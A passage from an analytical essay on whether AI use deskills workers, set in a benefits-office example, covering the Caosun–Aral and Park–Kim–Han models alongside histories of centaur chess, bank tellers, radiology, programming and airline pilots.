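Suppose such a trial shows that caseworkers who use AI on every claim lose skill. The director of the benefits office could believe the results and still leave the software as it is. In *The Augmentation Trap*, Caosun and Aral (2026) use a mathematical model to argue that this can be a rational choice, because the gains from AI come early and the harm from lost skill comes late. If they are right, warning managers about deskilling will not be enough to prevent it.

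### Output and skill

The model has one worker and one decision-maker, who chooses how much of the work to give to AI. The worker's output is

*p* = (1 − *u*)*S* + (*α* + *βS* − *γu*)*u*

and her skill changes over time according to

d*S*/d*t* = *κS̄*(1 − *u*) − *κS*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *p* | Output per year |
| *u* | AI use, from 0 (none) to 1 (AI does everything) |
| *S* | The worker's current skill, measured by what she would produce without AI |
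| *S̄* | The highest skill she can reach |
| *α* | What AI adds whoever uses it |
| *β* | How much more AI adds when a skilled person uses it |
| *γ* | How quickly AI's benefit shrinks as it takes on more of the work, since people hand over the easiest tasks first |
| *κ* | How fast she learns with practice and forgets without it |
| *δ* | The decision-maker's discount rate, which is higher for someone who cares less about the future |

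The first part of the output equation is what the worker produces herself, and the second is what AI adds. Filling in a standard report has a high *α* and a low *β*, because a beginner gets nearly as much from the software as a senior partner does. Advising a client on strategy has a low *α* and a high *β*. Both values depend on how people work with the software, so the same product can have different values in two offices.

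In the skill equation, the worker's skill moves towards *S̄*(1 − *u*), so someone who gives half her work to AI ends up with half the skill she could have had. The decision-maker knows this and chooses the level of AI use that maximizes total output, with later years counting for less.

### A worked case

In the simplest case *β* is 1, which means that AI adds the same amount for an expert and a novice. If *α*, *γ* and *S̄* are also 1, *κ* is 0.3 and *δ* is 0.1, the best level of use is

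*u* = [*α* − *κS̄*/(*δ* + *κ*)] / (2*γ*) = (1 − 0.75)/2 = 0.125

The 0.75 is the future output the worker loses by giving up practice. AI adds slightly more than that on the easiest tasks, so the decision-maker hands over an eighth of the work.

On the first day the worker still has all her skill, and output rises to 1 + 0.125 − 0.125², or 10.9% above the level without AI. Her skill then declines towards 0.875. After *t* years it is 0.875 + 0.125e^(−0.3*t*), while AI's contribution stays at 0.109. Output falls below the level without AI after (ln 8)/0.3, or about 6.9, years and eventually settles 1.6% below it.

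The decision-maker foresees the loss of skill and adopts AI anyway. At a discount rate of 0.1, a worker without AI is worth 1/0.1, or 10 years of full output. AI adds 1.09 years and the lost skill subtracts 0.94, for a total of 10.16. Even with no discounting, the early gains would outweigh the later losses for about 27 years, which is most of a career. A worker who made this choice for herself would have no reason to regret it.

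### When the manager leaves before the loss

The choice looks worse when one person makes it and another bears the loss. In an example with *α* at 0.8 and *β* at 1.3, Caosun and Aral compare a manager who expects to stay for three years (*δ* = 0.33) with a worker planning a ten-year career (*δ* = 0.10). The manager sets AI use at 0.26, while the worker would have chosen 0.14. The worker's skill ends up 14% lower than if she had made the choice herself.

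They define the augmentation trap as a deployment that leaves the worker worse off over her career than if AI had never arrived. In their example, she still ends up slightly better off under the manager's choice. They don't give a value for *γ*, but setting it to 1 reproduces their figures. With that value, her career is worth 10.25 under her own choice, 10.07 under the manager's and 10 without AI, so the manager's choice removes more than two-thirds of her gain from AI.

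The same manager does spring the trap in the skill-neutral case worked through above.

| | Worker chooses (ten-year horizon) | Manager chooses (three-year horizon) |
|---|---|---|
| AI use | 12.5% | 26.2% |
| Output at first, compared with no AI | +10.9% | +19.3% |
| Years until output falls below the no-AI level | 6.9 | 4.5 |
| Output in the long run, compared with no AI | −1.6% | −6.9% |
| Skill in the long run, as a share of the maximum | 87.5% | 73.8% |
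| Value of the worker's career (10 without AI) | 10.16 | 9.97 |

By the time output falls below its old level, the manager has probably moved on. If the director of the benefits office expects a promotion in three years, she could have a successful term and leave the decline to her successor. Caosun and Aral suggest making part of a manager's pay depend on how skilled her former staff are several years later, much as companies make executives wait to receive their shares.

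They also consider workers who value skill for its own sake or because it would help them find another job. In their worked example, a worker would not use AI at all if she placed an extra value on her skill equal to a third of what it adds to her output. A public agency could value exit capacity in a similar way. The basic model leaves out this value because a caseworker's ability to take over during an outage adds nothing to ordinary output.

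People can also see the loss coming and still give in to temptation. Fudenberg and Levine (2026), in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, model a junior researcher who chooses between a quick project and a slower, more valuable one. AI makes a beginner more likely to succeed but stops her from learning. Resisting an immediate reward takes effort, which grows with the square of the reward she gives up. Because AI increases that reward, it can make her worse off even if she never uses it, and can push her into doing the quick project by hand. AI can also encourage her to learn by making it less attractive to remain a beginner.

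If Fudenberg and Levine are right, the office has another reason to hide the system's recommendation on practice claims, because caseworkers who can see it will still be tempted to use it, even when ordered to ignore it.

### Why full substitution is only one of the outcomes

The model has five possible outcomes. The last two columns of the table show which values of *α* lead to each one when *β* is 1 and everything except *γ* is as in the worked case. Caosun and Aral use a *γ* of 0.15 for their own map of the regions. The examples, also theirs, are illustrations rather than measurements.

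| Region | What the decision-maker chooses | Long-run output, compared with no AI | Example | *α* if *γ* = 1 | *α* if *γ* = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | No AI | Same | Plumbing | Up to 0.75 | Up to 0.75 |
| II | Partial use | Lower | Entry-level financial analysis | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.75 to 1.05 |
| III | Full automation | Lower | Customer service scripts | Never | 1.05 to 1.15 |
| IV | Partial use | Higher | Experienced doctors with diagnostic AI | 1.25 to 2.75 | Never |
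| V | Full automation | Higher | Data entry | 2.75 and above | Above 1.15 |

The decision-maker in this model often chooses to use AI only partially, even though protecting human skill is not her goal. She does so because AI helps less with the harder tasks and because practice brings later benefits. This is evidence against the claim that assistance always drifts into replacement, at least while AI's abilities stay the same.

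Partial use can still amount to substitution. At an *α* of 2 in the worked case, AI does 62.5% of the work and output is 23% higher than without it. Caosun and Aral call this region (IV) augmentation, but the worker could produce only 37.5% of her former output alone. An office in that position would have lost most of its exit capacity, yet its annual reports would show it doing well.

If *β* is above 1, AI is more useful to workers with more skill, and the process corrects itself. A skilled worker uses AI heavily and loses some skill. AI then becomes less useful to her, so she uses it less and partly recovers her skill. Workers with the same potential all end up at the same skill level, wherever they started.

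When *β* is below 1, novices gain the most from AI, so they use it more, learn less and come to need it more. Experts hardly use it and keep improving. If this effect is strong enough, novices lose all their skill while experts reach their full potential. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) finds a similar split in another model, in which better AI widens the range of starting points that lead to lasting skill loss.

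Caosun and Aral give a numerical example in which novices who start below a third of their potential skill lose everything. But their formula produces that cut-off only if the manager puts no value on future skill. A manager with a ten-year horizon would do better to let even a complete beginner practise without AI (worth 25 in the example) than to automate her work (worth 15). With a three-year horizon, automation is the better choice, worth about 4.5 compared with about 3.5 for practice. The example therefore illustrates short-sighted management well, but it is weak evidence that managers who foresee the loss would still choose it.

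### What changes as AI improves

So far *α* has been fixed, which is unrealistic. In the worked case, AI use rises from 12.5% when *α* is 1 to 25% when it is 1.25, and reaches 100% at 2.75. At that point output is 75% above the level without AI, and the worker's skill declines to zero. Foreseeing the improvement in AI makes no difference to the decision-maker's choice, because in the skill-neutral case a unit of skill is worth the same however good the AI is.

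The threshold of 2.75 depends heavily on *γ*. If AI is almost as useful on hard tasks as on easy ones (*γ* = 0.15), full automation becomes the best choice at an *α* of 1.05. An office could then go from mostly manual work to full automation after a modest improvement in the software.

Caosun and Aral note that users tend to pay less attention as a tool becomes familiar, which lowers *β* even if the software stays the same. A deployment that began in region IV could then move into region II. This is drift in the sense used here, and the model may underestimate it because its equations hold *β* fixed.

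If AI keeps improving and nobody restricts its use, the model supports the view that augmentation only delays substitution. Output also ends up much higher, which is some reason to accept substitution. But the model leaves out the harm from errors, outages and decisions that nobody can explain. If the office withdrew the system after skill had fallen to zero, staff would produce 26% of their old output after a year of practice and 90% after almost eight years. In a benefits office, claimants would be waiting for their money during that time.

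### A model in which skill collapses

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, reach a more alarming conclusion. They predict that human skill will collapse once AI passes a critical level of capability, and that people will then find it almost impossible to recover. With some of their Greek letters changed to avoid confusion with the first model, their equations are

d*H*/d*t* = *a*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *fHD*

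d*D*/d*t* = *g*(*K* − *H*)*D*(1 − *D*) + *cD*(1 − *D*)*D̄*

*H* is human skill, *D* is the share of work people delegate to AI, and *K* is how capable the AI is, all on a scale from 0 to 1. People learn at rate *a* and forget at rate *f*, and *ε* is a small number that lets someone with no skill begin to learn. *D̄* is average delegation. People delegate more when AI is better than they are (*g* sets how strongly they respond) and when others around them delegate (*c* sets how strongly they copy).

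Nobody in this model weighs the future, so it cannot show what a far-sighted manager would do. The two models also make very different assumptions about learning. Caosun and Aral assume that the people furthest below their potential learn fastest, whereas Park and colleagues assume that people with almost no skill learn very slowly because they have little to build on.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 time steps at different levels of AI capability (*K*). When *K* was below 0.80, average skill stayed above 0.80. Average skill ended at 0.59 when *K* was 0.85, at 0.16 when *K* was 0.90 and at 0.05 when *K* was 0.95. They put the critical threshold at about 0.85, where skill falls most steeply.

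That number depends on choices in the simulation. The simulated people started with a skill of about 0.8, learned at a rate of 0.05 and forgot at 0.03. Other settings put the threshold between about 0.82 and 0.92. In the equations without random variation, full human skill remains stable as long as *K* is below 1, and people who start at 0.95 and delegate very little stay close to full skill until *K* reaches 1. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis from the model rather than an established fact.

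They estimate *K* for real systems by dividing an AI model's scores on four tests of knowledge, coding, medicine and law by human experts' scores. By this measure GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. Newer systems are probably at or near 1, and above 1 the equations lead to complete dependence from any starting skill. This would be a strong argument for inevitability if exam scores were a good measure of how much work people hand over.

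Professional Go players improved after AI overtook them. They are a counterexample because they have to play without AI, however good it becomes. The equations have no term for such a rule, although the simulations include compulsory practice.

### Where the forgetting rates come from

Park and colleagues say they calibrated the model to education, medicine, navigation and aviation. In each field they took one measured decline and worked out the rate that would produce it:

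*f* = −ln(1 − decline)/time

The Polish endoscopists' performance fell by 21% in relative terms over 12 weeks, or about 2% per week. At that rate, they would lose almost two-thirds of their skill in a year, but one measurement cannot show whether the decline continues, levels off or reverses. The calculation also assumes that the whole fall was lost skill, which the study could not establish.

The other three estimates have similar problems. The education figure comes from students who practised with AI and then did 17% worse in an exam than students who had practised without it, so it may measure what they never learned rather than what they forgot. For pilots, Park and colleagues treat a 38% failure rate on a test as a 38% loss of skill. For navigation, they infer a decline of about 30% from a correlation between GPS use and poorer spatial memory.

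Park and colleagues also fitted the skill equation to mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet access as a stand-in for delegation. The equation matched the 102 scores well with only three parameters. But people use the internet for many things besides avoiding mathematics, and nearly all the scores date from before ChatGPT. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the match does not show that technology caused the decline.

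### How irreversible is it?

Park and colleagues write that a society would need centuries of practice to recover from a decade of delegation. The claim that recovery is nearly impossible is less secure than it sounds. Their supplement says that regaining half of full skill from nothing takes about 2,000 time steps, but their main text gives a recovery time of 77.8 steps for the same value of *ε*.

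Solving the skill equation with no delegation gives a recovery time of about 92 steps. The figure of 2,000 appears to come from the very slow initial rate of learning, but in the equation learning speeds up as skill returns. People who delegate everything lose half their skill in about 23 steps, so recovery takes about four times as long as loss. That is serious for an institution, but the loss is far from permanent.

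A time step in these simulations has no fixed length, so nobody can convert 92 steps into years. In Caosun and Aral's model, people who stop using AI take 2.3 years to regain half of what they lost, but that figure comes from setting *κ* at 0.3 rather than from data. Neither model allows for hiring people who learned the work elsewhere.

### The 20% practice rule

Park and colleagues recommend that people do at least 20% of tasks without AI, or one day in a five-day week. They report that this preserves 92% more skill than having no rule, which doesn't mean that people keep 92% of their skill. The table shows the results of their simulations at a *K* of 0.90.

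| Share of work people must do without AI | Average skill at the end |
|---|---|
| No rule | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

People in these simulations started with a skill of about 0.8 and still lost more than 60% of it under the 20% rule. Park and colleagues treat 0.5 as the minimum for resilience, and only the 40% rule keeps skill that high. Even with no rule, people are forced to practice sometimes, because the AI fails in 5% of time steps.

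In Caosun and Aral's equations, too, a weekly practice day preserves little skill by itself. Long-run skill equals the share of work that people do themselves, so a caseworker who decides 20% of claims alone and leaves the rest entirely to AI ends up with 20% of her potential skill. If the AI does only half the work on the other claims, she does 60% of the work overall and keeps 60% of her potential skill. How she and the AI divide the work on the other four days therefore matters more than the practice day.

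The figure of 20% has no firm theoretical basis, then, and a benefits office should treat it only as a starting point.

### What the models assume, and how to test them

Both models assume, but do not demonstrate, that using AI takes away practice and therefore reduces skill. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) acknowledges a similar assumption in its own model, where AI replaces human effort one for one and skill loss follows "mechanically". Caosun and Aral also acknowledge that their results do not apply to tools that teach, and that people who lose one skill to AI may gain another.

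A rough check against the Polish study shows how uncertain the speeds are. The doctors used AI in 53% of their examinations. With *κ* at 0.3, the first model predicts that their skill would fall by about 4% in three months, but their detection rate fell by 21%. If the whole fall was lost skill, *κ* would have to be about 2, and a far-sighted decision-maker in the worked case would give AI only 2% of the work instead of 12.5%. If the doctors were just paying less attention, the study provides very little evidence about *κ*.

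Caosun and Aral compared part of their model with existing experiments. As a stand-in for *β*, they used a measure of how much judgement an occupation requires, and it separated the studies in which AI helped weaker workers most from those in which it helped stronger workers most. That comparison covers only short-run gains, not any later loss of skill. Surveys don't establish such a loss either. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that a link between heavy AI use and weaker critical thinking at one moment does not show that anyone's skill declined.

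Caosun and Aral propose an experiment much like the benefits agency's trial. If that trial added groups with intermediate levels of AI use, it could also test their model's prediction that each equal increase in use lowers long-run skill by the same amount.

They also suggest randomly assigning some managers to short-term bonuses and others to rewards based on several years' results. If short-sightedness explains overuse, managers with short-term bonuses should choose more AI, and their staff should lose more skill, but only in deployments near region II. If both groups chose the same amount of AI, short-sightedness would be a poor explanation, and changing how agencies pay their managers would probably not help.

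An agency could test for a collapse by giving similar offices systems of different quality and seeing whether staff skill falls gradually or drops suddenly from one quality level to the next. All the systems would have to be good enough to use on real claims, which limits the range the agency could test.

The two models differ most about recovery. Suppose an agency withdraws the software and retrains two groups of caseworkers, one that has kept half of its potential skill and one that has kept only 5%. In Caosun and Aral's equations, the weaker group at first improves almost twice as fast as the stronger one. In Park and colleagues' equations, it improves less than a quarter as fast. A few months of test scores could show which model is closer to the truth, and so how long an office can safely wait before repairing a lapse.

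## Does the human contribution survive as machines improve?

Even if the benefits office keeps every caseworker's skills intact, the software could become so good that the caseworkers have nothing to add. Chess players, bank tellers, radiologists and programmers have all worked alongside machines that kept improving, with very different results.

### Chess: an advantage that faded

Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997 and then promoted a form of chess in which players could consult a program. Top players competed this way in León, Spain, from 1998. A team of people and programs came to be called a centaur.

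In June 2005, the most famous centaur won an online "freestyle" tournament, which allowed any kind of help. The winners were two American amateurs, rated 1685 and 1398, who used three computers, as ChessBase reported in *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). They won the final 2.5 to 1.5 against a grandmaster and his highly rated partner, who also had computers. Some of the grandmasters in the event were rated 1,000 points above them, a gap at which the weaker player would normally score about one point in 300 games. Hydra, a chess supercomputer, did not reach the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005).

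*Effective Generative AI* (2024) quotes Kasparov's conclusion that a weak chess player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong computer, and even a strong player with a machine but a worse process. People in these teams decided how long to spend on a move, which lines to examine more deeply, and which program to believe when two disagreed. Amateurs could do this without calculating further ahead than their programs.

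Centaurs consistently took first place in the eight big freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008. The evidence on the quality of their moves is mixed. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a later engine to grade games from those years. Centaurs produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the engine's preferred move. But when he measured how much each mistake worsened the player's position, engines playing alone did slightly better.

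*What are humans still good for?* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) reported that some players suspected a person working with a chess program no longer had an advantage over the program alone in games of about 90 minutes, though they still did in games with a day for each move. A person needs time to improve on the program's moves, and under time pressure her interventions may only add mistakes.

The next year's results were close. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, reported that after 18 of 29 rounds, centaurs had won 24 games, lost 13 and drawn 59 against engines playing alone, which is 55.7% of the points. But the centaurs had played White, who moves first, more often than the engines had. Adjusting for this lowers their score to 54.4%, a lead small enough to be luck. Against one private engine running on powerful hardware, they only broke even.

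In a 2017 tournament, the difference between centaurs and engines playing alone was hard to find. A participant's unofficial table, in the forum thread *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017* by Ozymandias and Steamhammer, covers 20 rounds. Among entrants with at least 18 games in one mode, engines playing alone took the top two places and centaurs the next three, with only 13 rating points between first and fifth. The participant warned that the mode was sometimes recorded incorrectly, and he had changed some results himself.

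People kept contributing for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days to think and the rules permit engines. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards (2023) recalls that Hans Berliner won an early world championship with twelve more wins than losses. Edwards won the 32nd championship with two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. As late as 2017 he could still beat a strong opponent with an idea that engines had missed. He blames newer neural-network engines for the change. *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (Williamson, 2023) quotes a player who in November 2023 expected perhaps one win in the next final, from somebody miscopying the engine's move.

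The human contribution fades before the machine is perfect, and *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) studied why, using two chess programs. One imitated a good human player, and the other had learned by playing itself. When they disagreed on a move, a third program, the manager, chose between their moves. When the two players were about equally strong, they scored 0.40 and 0.35 points per game alone against a common opponent, and 0.54 together with a trained manager.

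As Shoresh and Loewenstein replaced the self-taught program with stronger versions, the gain shrank and then vanished. Yet the weaker player still had good moves to offer. A manager that could simulate the rest of the game after each move still achieved a considerable gain by picking the weaker player's move on rare occasions, but no realistic manager could tell which moves those were. The caseworkers who review a system with a 1% error rate are in a similar position. They still catch real errors, but they overturn more correct decisions than wrong ones.

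Computers have since taken over even the choice between programs. In 2024, Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* described a DeepMind system that combined up to ten differently trained versions of a chess program and played better than the original alone.

Human chess has meanwhile flourished. Stafford notes in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that more people play than ever before and that the human world championship draws bigger audiences. Human chess survives because its rules, like those of Go, forbid engines during play. Spectators want to see people compete, but a benefit claimant has no such reason to prefer a human decision. A rule that keeps caseworkers in charge would need another justification, such as the claimant's right to an explanation.

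### Bank tellers: forty good years

Bank of America piloted a recognisably modern cash machine in September 1969, according to Bankrate. The economist James Bessen later found from employment figures that the number of US tellers held steady and even rose slightly as the machines spread (Conversable Economist, 2015). His explanation is that each branch needed fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them.

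This stopped working around 2010. The number of US bank branches peaked that year at more than 90,000 and had fallen by roughly 20,000 by 2023, according to the Richmond Fed, part of the US central bank. Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* counts just over 340,000 remaining teller jobs, nearly 30% fewer than in 2010. Government forecasters had expected a smaller decline, from 520,000 in 2014 to 480,000 in 2024, Metro reported.

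A popular explanation is that smartphones reduced the number of teller jobs where cash machines had not, because customers who bank by phone don't need a branch. The timing fits. Losing 20,000 of 90,000 branches is a 22% fall, and closures on that scale could account for most of the lost jobs without any change in the number of tellers per branch.

But cash machines were still taking over tellers' work more than thirty years after they arrived, because banks kept giving them more to do. At JPMorgan Chase, tellers handled 90% of deposits in 2007 and 42% in 2014, according to Business Insider's *Bye bye, bank tellers*. Cash machines gained 38 of those 48 percentage points and phones gained 10. A deposit cost the bank 65 cents with a teller, 8 cents at a machine and 3 cents by phone. Phones may then have removed the reason to keep branches open.

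Both sides of the argument about AI cite bank tellers, but the example concerns jobs more than judgement. Cash machines never helped tellers make decisions. They replaced tellers at one task from the start, and for decades banks had other work for them. Fortune (2016) reported a Citi forecast that banks would move staff from transactions to advice. Any teller who made that move is no longer counted as a teller but still has a job.

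### Radiologists: more work than predicted

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Deena Mousa wrote in *Works in Progress* that US hospitals offered about 1,200 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, a record. The New York Times reported the same year that the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had been thinking only of image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

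That reply shows how hard it is to refute the claim about delay. Reading images is only part of a radiologist's job, and demand for scans has grown, so AI could take over much of the reading while employment kept rising.

The best evidence of AI taking over the reading of mammograms comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden led by Kristina Lång. Two radiologists there normally read each mammogram. In the trial, half of about 106,000 women had this usual double reading. For the other half, an AI system first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI's marks to guide them.

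The radiologists in the AI group made 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with a similar rate of false alarms. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. The trial's final results, published in 2026, therefore counted the cancers that women discovered between screenings, which are often cancers that screening missed. The AI group did no worse, with 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 in the group without AI, though the difference could be due to chance.

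For most mammograms, then, the AI replaced the second reader. This was deliberate, followed a protocol and was tested against a control group. A radiologist still looked at every image, so the screening programme had not handed all the judgement to the AI. But the remaining reader saw the AI's assessment, and the trial did not test how well she would have done without it. Replacing the second reader also removes almost half of the readings on which radiologists practise. MASAI's results do not show whether a programme could safely let AI clear the lowest-risk images alone, because a radiologist read those too.

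### Programmers: from completion to delegation

*The centaur programmer* (2023) used the 2005 freestyle chess tournament to predict that programmers working with AI would be more effective than AI alone. At the time, most AI coding tools completed a line or a function while the programmer typed. She read each suggestion before accepting or rejecting it, so she stayed familiar with the code. With an agent, she describes what she wants, and the software edits files, runs tests and returns the finished work.

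Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. It also says Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Both figures are self-reported by Anthropic, which sells Claude and used its own models to rate who was leading the research.

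Anthropic's Economic Index is more reassuring about ordinary use, since augmentation was still slightly more common than automation on Claude.ai in the January 2026 edition. But that comparison covers only chat, and people go back and forth much less in Claude Code, even when they want the same output, such as a blog post. If people start using Claude Code for the tasks they used to hand over in chat, augmentation will make up a larger share of the remaining chats, even though nobody is working more closely with the AI.

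These percentages also don't show whether the human contribution is still worth having. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) warn in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a review of chess research, that people can do better with a machine's help without adding anything to what the machine can do alone. In freestyle tournaments, it was possible to check for this because some engines played alone. A software company would have to give similar projects to agents working with engineers and agents working without them, then track faults, repairs and whether customers wanted the result.

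### The case that judgement becomes more valuable

A programmer who no longer writes code may spend her time deciding what to build. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, argue that cheaper execution makes such decisions worth more. In their model, someone improves a piece of work step by step until she can't think of another improvement. If *q* is the chance that she spots the next one and *M* is the net gain from carrying it out, the expected value of the whole process is

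*V* = *qM*/(1 − *q*)

Suppose one designer has a *q* of 0.5 and another has a *q* of 0.8. When *M* is 1, their work is worth 1 and 4. A tool that doubles *M* raises these values to 2 and 8, so the difference grows from 3 to 6. The tool makes skill at drawing or calculating matter less, but it makes it more important to see what needs doing, an ability Agrawal and colleagues call opportunity judgement. In the benefits office, a caseworker might use it to notice that a man who doesn't qualify for one benefit would qualify for another.

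Their result is weaker for what they call payoff judgement, knowing what to do once the facts are clear. A doctor who knows the right treatment for each disease gains more from a better diagnosis than one who doesn't. But she also puts less effort into the diagnosis when AI helps, and if her effort falls far enough, the AI no longer makes her judgement more valuable. Payoff judgement is closer to what most caseworkers do.

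Agrawal and colleagues also conclude, contrary to the delayed-substitution view, that firms may have less reason to automate as a tool improves, if the improvement makes good judgement more valuable. To automate a process fully, somebody has to specify the judgement in advance, and that fixed rule would waste more of what the better tool can do.

The history of chess suggests where this argument could fail. For some years, the judgement to choose between engines was worth more than skill at the board, but then a program learned to make that choice. The formula treats *q* the same whether it belongs to a person or to software, and Agrawal and colleagues accept that generative AI supplies some of both kinds of judgement. Once AI supplies that judgement, a person adds value only through opportunities the AI would have missed.

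### Who checks the work?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues, in answer to Agrawal and colleagues, that as AI agents learn to plan and act for themselves, they take over the judgement that the bicycle model reserves for people. Verification, the work of finding out whether an agent did the right thing, remains scarce. Computing power keeps reducing the cost of doing a task, but the cost of checking it depends on human time and on how long the consequences take to appear.

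This helps explain why AI spread first in chat, images and short pieces of code, where a person can judge the output in seconds. The danger is in work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to check. A firm can profit from using AI for such work because it benefits from the output immediately, while other people bear part of the harm from hidden errors. Deciding benefit claims is an example if a refusal takes an hour to check and families who are wrongly refused never appeal.

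Having another AI do the checking would make it cheaper, but *Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls the security this gives an illusion, because the two systems may share the same blind spots. Suppose the benefits system gets 5% of claims wrong and an AI checker misses one error in ten. If the misses are random, only 0.5% of claims end up wrong. But if half of the errors come from blind spots the two systems share, the checker misses all of those (2.5% of claims) and a tenth of the rest (0.25%). Then 2.75% of claims end up wrong, more than five times as many.

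Even that flawed AI checker catches 45% of the errors, compared with 80% for the office's practised caseworkers and 10% for those out of practice. An office that has let its reviewers' skills fade would therefore make fewer mistakes with the AI checker, and AI would take over verification as it did the original decisions. Practised caseworkers remain useful here mainly because they make different mistakes from the AI, so the planted-error test should include errors that the AI checker is known to miss.

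In some work, verification seems easy to automate. Chess has a clear result, so a program can play millions of games and learn which of two engines to trust. Software tests can check part of a programmer's work in a similar way, though a program can pass every test and still do something the customer never wanted. Benefit decisions have no such clear result. When the correct answer depends on whether somebody had a good reason to leave her job, people have to supply the standard used to train or measure an automated checker.

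### Which histories fit "always, with a delay"

| History | Period of working together | How long it lasted | What ended or sustained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess with engines allowed | 1998 to about 2014–2017, and somewhat later in correspondence games | 16 to 19 years, or about 25 in correspondence chess | Engines improved until people could no longer tell when to overrule them |
| Bank tellers | 1969 to about 2010 | About 40 years | New branches sustained the jobs, until phones and more capable cash machines reduced the need for them |
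| Radiology | 2016 to the present | 10 years so far | Growing demand, other duties, and rules that keep a human reader |
| Programming | From about 2021 | About 4 years before agents began to write whole files | Agents took over execution, while people still supervise |

Freestyle chess, in which people play with engines, fits the claim best. People at first added something to the engines' play, but their contribution disappeared as the engines improved, even though every team was still free to keep its human member. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) concludes more generally that a human contribution can become neutral or even harmful as a machine gets stronger. But no rule or law gave people a role in freestyle chess, and only the result counted.

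The view that assistance leads to replacement after a delay fits bank tellers only if substitution means the loss of jobs, and even then hundreds of thousands of tellers remain. It does not fit radiology so far. The date Hinton gave in his forecast has passed, though someone who holds this view can say that ten years is too short. The view fits programming as far as writing code is concerned, where the change took less time than in the other cases, but there is still little evidence about deciding what to build.

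Four cases can't establish "always", and these four are not a random sample. People tell these stories because the machine improved a great deal or because a famous prediction failed. They pay little attention to a hospital that used a mediocre tool for advice and dropped it after two years, or to expert work in which a machine has helped for decades.

Counting only finished cases also makes augmentation look shorter than it is. Suppose ten offices adopt a system. In three of them, augmentation ends after 5, 10 and 15 years, while in the other seven it continues after 20. The finished cases last 10 years on average, but the average for all ten is at least 17 years and still rising. Recording radiology today as a ten-year augmentation would similarly understate its length, because it hasn't ended.

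The cases also differ in how easy it is to see the human contribution disappear. Vaccaro and colleagues could compare people, AI and the two together because the experiments recorded all three. Freestyle players learned within a few years that they were no longer helping, because engines playing alone took half the points against them. An office that never tests its software or its caseworkers alone on a sample of claims could go years without noticing that the caseworkers no longer help.

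## Can an institution keep up the effort for decades? The case of airline pilots

Airline flying is the best candidate for augmentation that institutions have kept up for decades. Pilots have used autopilots for generations, yet airlines still regularly check whether they can manage without them. Once or twice a year, pilots return to a simulator, where an instructor or examiner simulates equipment failures and watches how they respond.

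### What the automation does

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes how pilots and automation share the work. A flight management computer stores the route and guides the aircraft along it. The autopilot moves the controls, and the autothrottle sets the engine power. When a pilot flies by hand, a display called the flight director can still show which control movements to make. Another system detects instrument failures and recommends how to respond to many of them. Most of this equipment follows rules that engineers wrote, so it behaves more predictably than an AI system trained on data.

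Pilots program the route, normally take off and land by hand, and check the computer's work, for example by estimating themselves when to start the descent. They also decide whether to fly around a storm or land somewhere else. The autopilot has replaced manual flying in cruise, but people still make the main decisions over the whole flight. This counts as augmentation under the definition used here only if the pilots could also complete the flight without the automation.

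According to Forbes' *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*, a 1950s cockpit held a captain, a co-pilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Modern airliners have only the first two. Manufacturers designed cockpits for smaller crews and regulators approved them, so the change was a deliberate choice rather than drift, though someone who believes that augmentation only delays substitution could see today's two pilots as what remains of a slow replacement.

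### Who makes pilots practise, and who pays

Airline pilots in the United States and Europe must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. A pilot who falls short has to catch up, often in a simulator, before she can carry passengers again. If she fails her regular simulator check, she can't fly for the airline until she has retrained and passed.

None of this determines how much she flies by hand on an ordinary trip. Regulators mostly rely on advice for that. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both encouraged airlines to give pilots more manual flying, and the FAA published further guidance in 2022. A regulator can check landings and test results against an airline's records, but it can do little to enforce advice. Of the 16 airline pilots in Casner and colleagues' study, 11 at least sometimes switched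 off the autopilot to keep their skills sharp, but only two ever switched off the flight director as well.

Airlines pay for the simulators, the instructors and the second pilot, and recover what they can through fares. Competing airlines have to meet the same minimum standards, so none can undercut the others by dropping simulator checks. This removes much of the competitive disadvantage that, on the delayed-substitution view, any firm faces if it keeps people in practice.

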